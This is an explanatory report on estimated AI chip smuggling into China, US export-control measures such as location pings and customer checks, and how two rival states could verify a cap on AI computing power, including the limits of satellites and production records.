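If detected cases accounted for 150,000 H100-equivalents entering China (an illustrative figure), the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.5 million at 10%. Epoch AI considers both rates possible and uses a median of 25%.

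Known allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up about 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia's count didn't show where the missing chips were, and they may not all have gone to China.

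Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone (range 20,000 to 800,000). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 194,000 to 1.3 million). The overlap is weak corroboration because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its market estimate.

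### Location checks, registries and customer checks

In late 2026 Congress came close to requiring location checks. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reports that the bill contains three export-control measures and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The Chip Security Act concerns monitoring, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking tools. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

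*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which may differ from the final text. That version gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. The mechanism could be physical, such as periodic audits of the data centre, or built into the chip's hardware or software.

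The strictest option is a location "ping". A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip's distance from the server is at most

d = c × t ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. A reply after 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. A slow network only makes a chip seem farther away, so a smuggler can't fake a nearer location without the key. A smuggler can disconnect the chip, though, and its silence would then show that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone.

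The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

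Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, sensibly objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move chips in or out beforehand. Even a real inspection may come at the wrong time. Nvidia required an on-site check of the installation for one broker's $120 million order because of its size, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly diverted.

In-house chips raise a different problem, because the company being monitored designs the device used to monitor it. Google could in principle keep copies of its TPUs' keys, and a small machine near the server could then use them to respond in place of a chip thousands of kilometres away. Google has little reason to do this to evade American smuggling laws, but a government hiding chips from a rival would have a strong one. Foreign inspectors therefore couldn't rely on pings from Huawei's chips unless they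 could examine the hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) gives firmware tracking only a supplementary role in its draft treaty.

Customer checks are already law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies, requires data centres abroad, foreign foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including for any indirect Chinese ownership. Morrison Foerster notes that linked data centres count together, so a cloud company can't stay below the rule's limit by splitting a customer's work between sites. By rated speed, the limit equals about 325 of Google's Ironwood TPUs. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

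An older rule, which the November rule tightened, requires foundries and packaging companies to treat an advanced chip from an unapproved designer as a restricted AI chip until they can show otherwise. It is the closest existing measure to supervision at the factory, but it is meant to catch suspicious designers, not to count each AI company's chips.

| Measure | Status on 9 December 2026 | In-house chips made by TSMC | Chips made in China |
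|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | In the defence bill | Only those that go abroad | No |
| Chip registry | Proposal | Yes, if foundries or packagers report every chip | Only if China agrees |
| Checks on data centre customers | In force | Only those abroad | Not in practice |
| Checks by foundries and packagers | In force, tightened in November | Mainly those from unapproved designers | Not at SMIC |
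| Reports by cloud companies | Bill introduced in June | Yes, but voluntary | No |

The last row refers to the Cloud Security Act. It would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

Nearly all these measures are meant to keep American technology away from China. None would give the US government a full count of the chips inside the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. A registry could, and packaging would be a good place to start it, since that is the step at which logic dies and memory become one identifiable chip, and TSMC does most of it. The registry would have to add new packaging plants as they open, including any inside an AI company's own factory.

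### A cap between two states with their own fabs

Suppose two rival states each agree to add no more than 1 million H100-equivalents of computing power a year. Each has its own fabs, so neither can ask TSMC for the other's figures. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would check each other in such a case.

State A would first want a list of State B's chipmaking tools. As long as both countries use ASML's machines, the company's sales and service records provide an outside check on that list. If B builds its own lithography machines, A would also have to inspect the toolmaker. A secret fab is an unlikely way to cheat for now. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a fab capable of making frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to hide.

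Inspectors can't tell from a known fab's tools how many AI chips it makes, because the same machines print phone processors. They would need to see the wafers. AI and phone wafers are fairly easy to tell apart, since an Ascend 950 die has almost three times the area of Huawei's latest phone processor, but it is harder to determine the yield, or the share of dies that work.

Say that B declares 5,000 wafers a month of a chip like the 950, which has two dies and half the power of an H100. Each wafer has room for about 143 dies. Ignoring losses in packaging, a year's output would be:

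- at the declared yield of 45%: 1.93 million chips, or 0.97 million H100-equivalents
- at a true yield of 55%: 2.36 million chips, or 1.18 million H100-equivalents

State B could declare every wafer honestly, appear to be just under the cap, and have 430,000 chips left over. To rule this out, A's inspectors would have to watch the dies being tested or count the rejects. B would resist, because yields are among a foundry's most valuable secrets and A could infer from them how advanced B's industry was. If both states trusted a neutral body, its inspectors could make these checks and report only the number of working dies.

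A could also check separately for hidden chips by tracking memory. If each chip needed eight stacks of HBM, as the Ascend 910C does, B would also have to conceal about 3.4 million stacks, probably at another company's factory, and falsify the chip and memory records so that they matched. But this check fails for a chip like the 950PR, which seems to use memory similar to that in phones. At 128 gigabytes each, 430,000 hidden chips would need about 55 million gigabytes, the amount in 4.6 million phones with 12 gigabytes each. A diversion of that size would be hard to notice in a large phone industry's supplies, so A would also have to inspect packaging.

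B's 430,000 extra chips would draw about 450 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's figures for Huawei's data centre in Horinger, which imply about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody is hiding them. An automated classifier they cite found every such site in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. To avoid detection, B would therefore have to spread the chips across at least 45 small sites or disguise larger ones.

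Ten megawatts can run about 10,000 H100s, but only about 4,800 H100-equivalents of Ascends at Horinger's rate. Inefficient chips are easier to find because they use more electricity for the same computing power, so B's hidden computing power will become harder to detect as its chips become more efficient.

Below 10 megawatts, AI sites quickly become harder to spot as they get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records don't solve the problem, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as that container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operators actively conceal them.

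Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest gathering other evidence by checking the records of companies that supply data centre equipment, and by comparing buildings with their plans to find hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Scher and colleagues add interviews and whistleblower protection, because building and running a data centre takes many people.

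Cheating would be easiest to detect if B built a new fab, diverted large amounts of HBM or put the chips in one big data centre. It would be hardest to detect if B used chips it already had when the agreement began, because production records made after that date would not include them and small groups of chips could stay in ordinary buildings. For China, the uncertainty range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, more than Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

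How much this matters depends on the limit. A few thousand hidden chips would make little difference to a cap of 1 million H100-equivalents a year. But according to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Satellites can reliably find only clusters at least about 600 times that size, so the treaty would depend almost entirely on accurate production records and honest declarations of existing chips.
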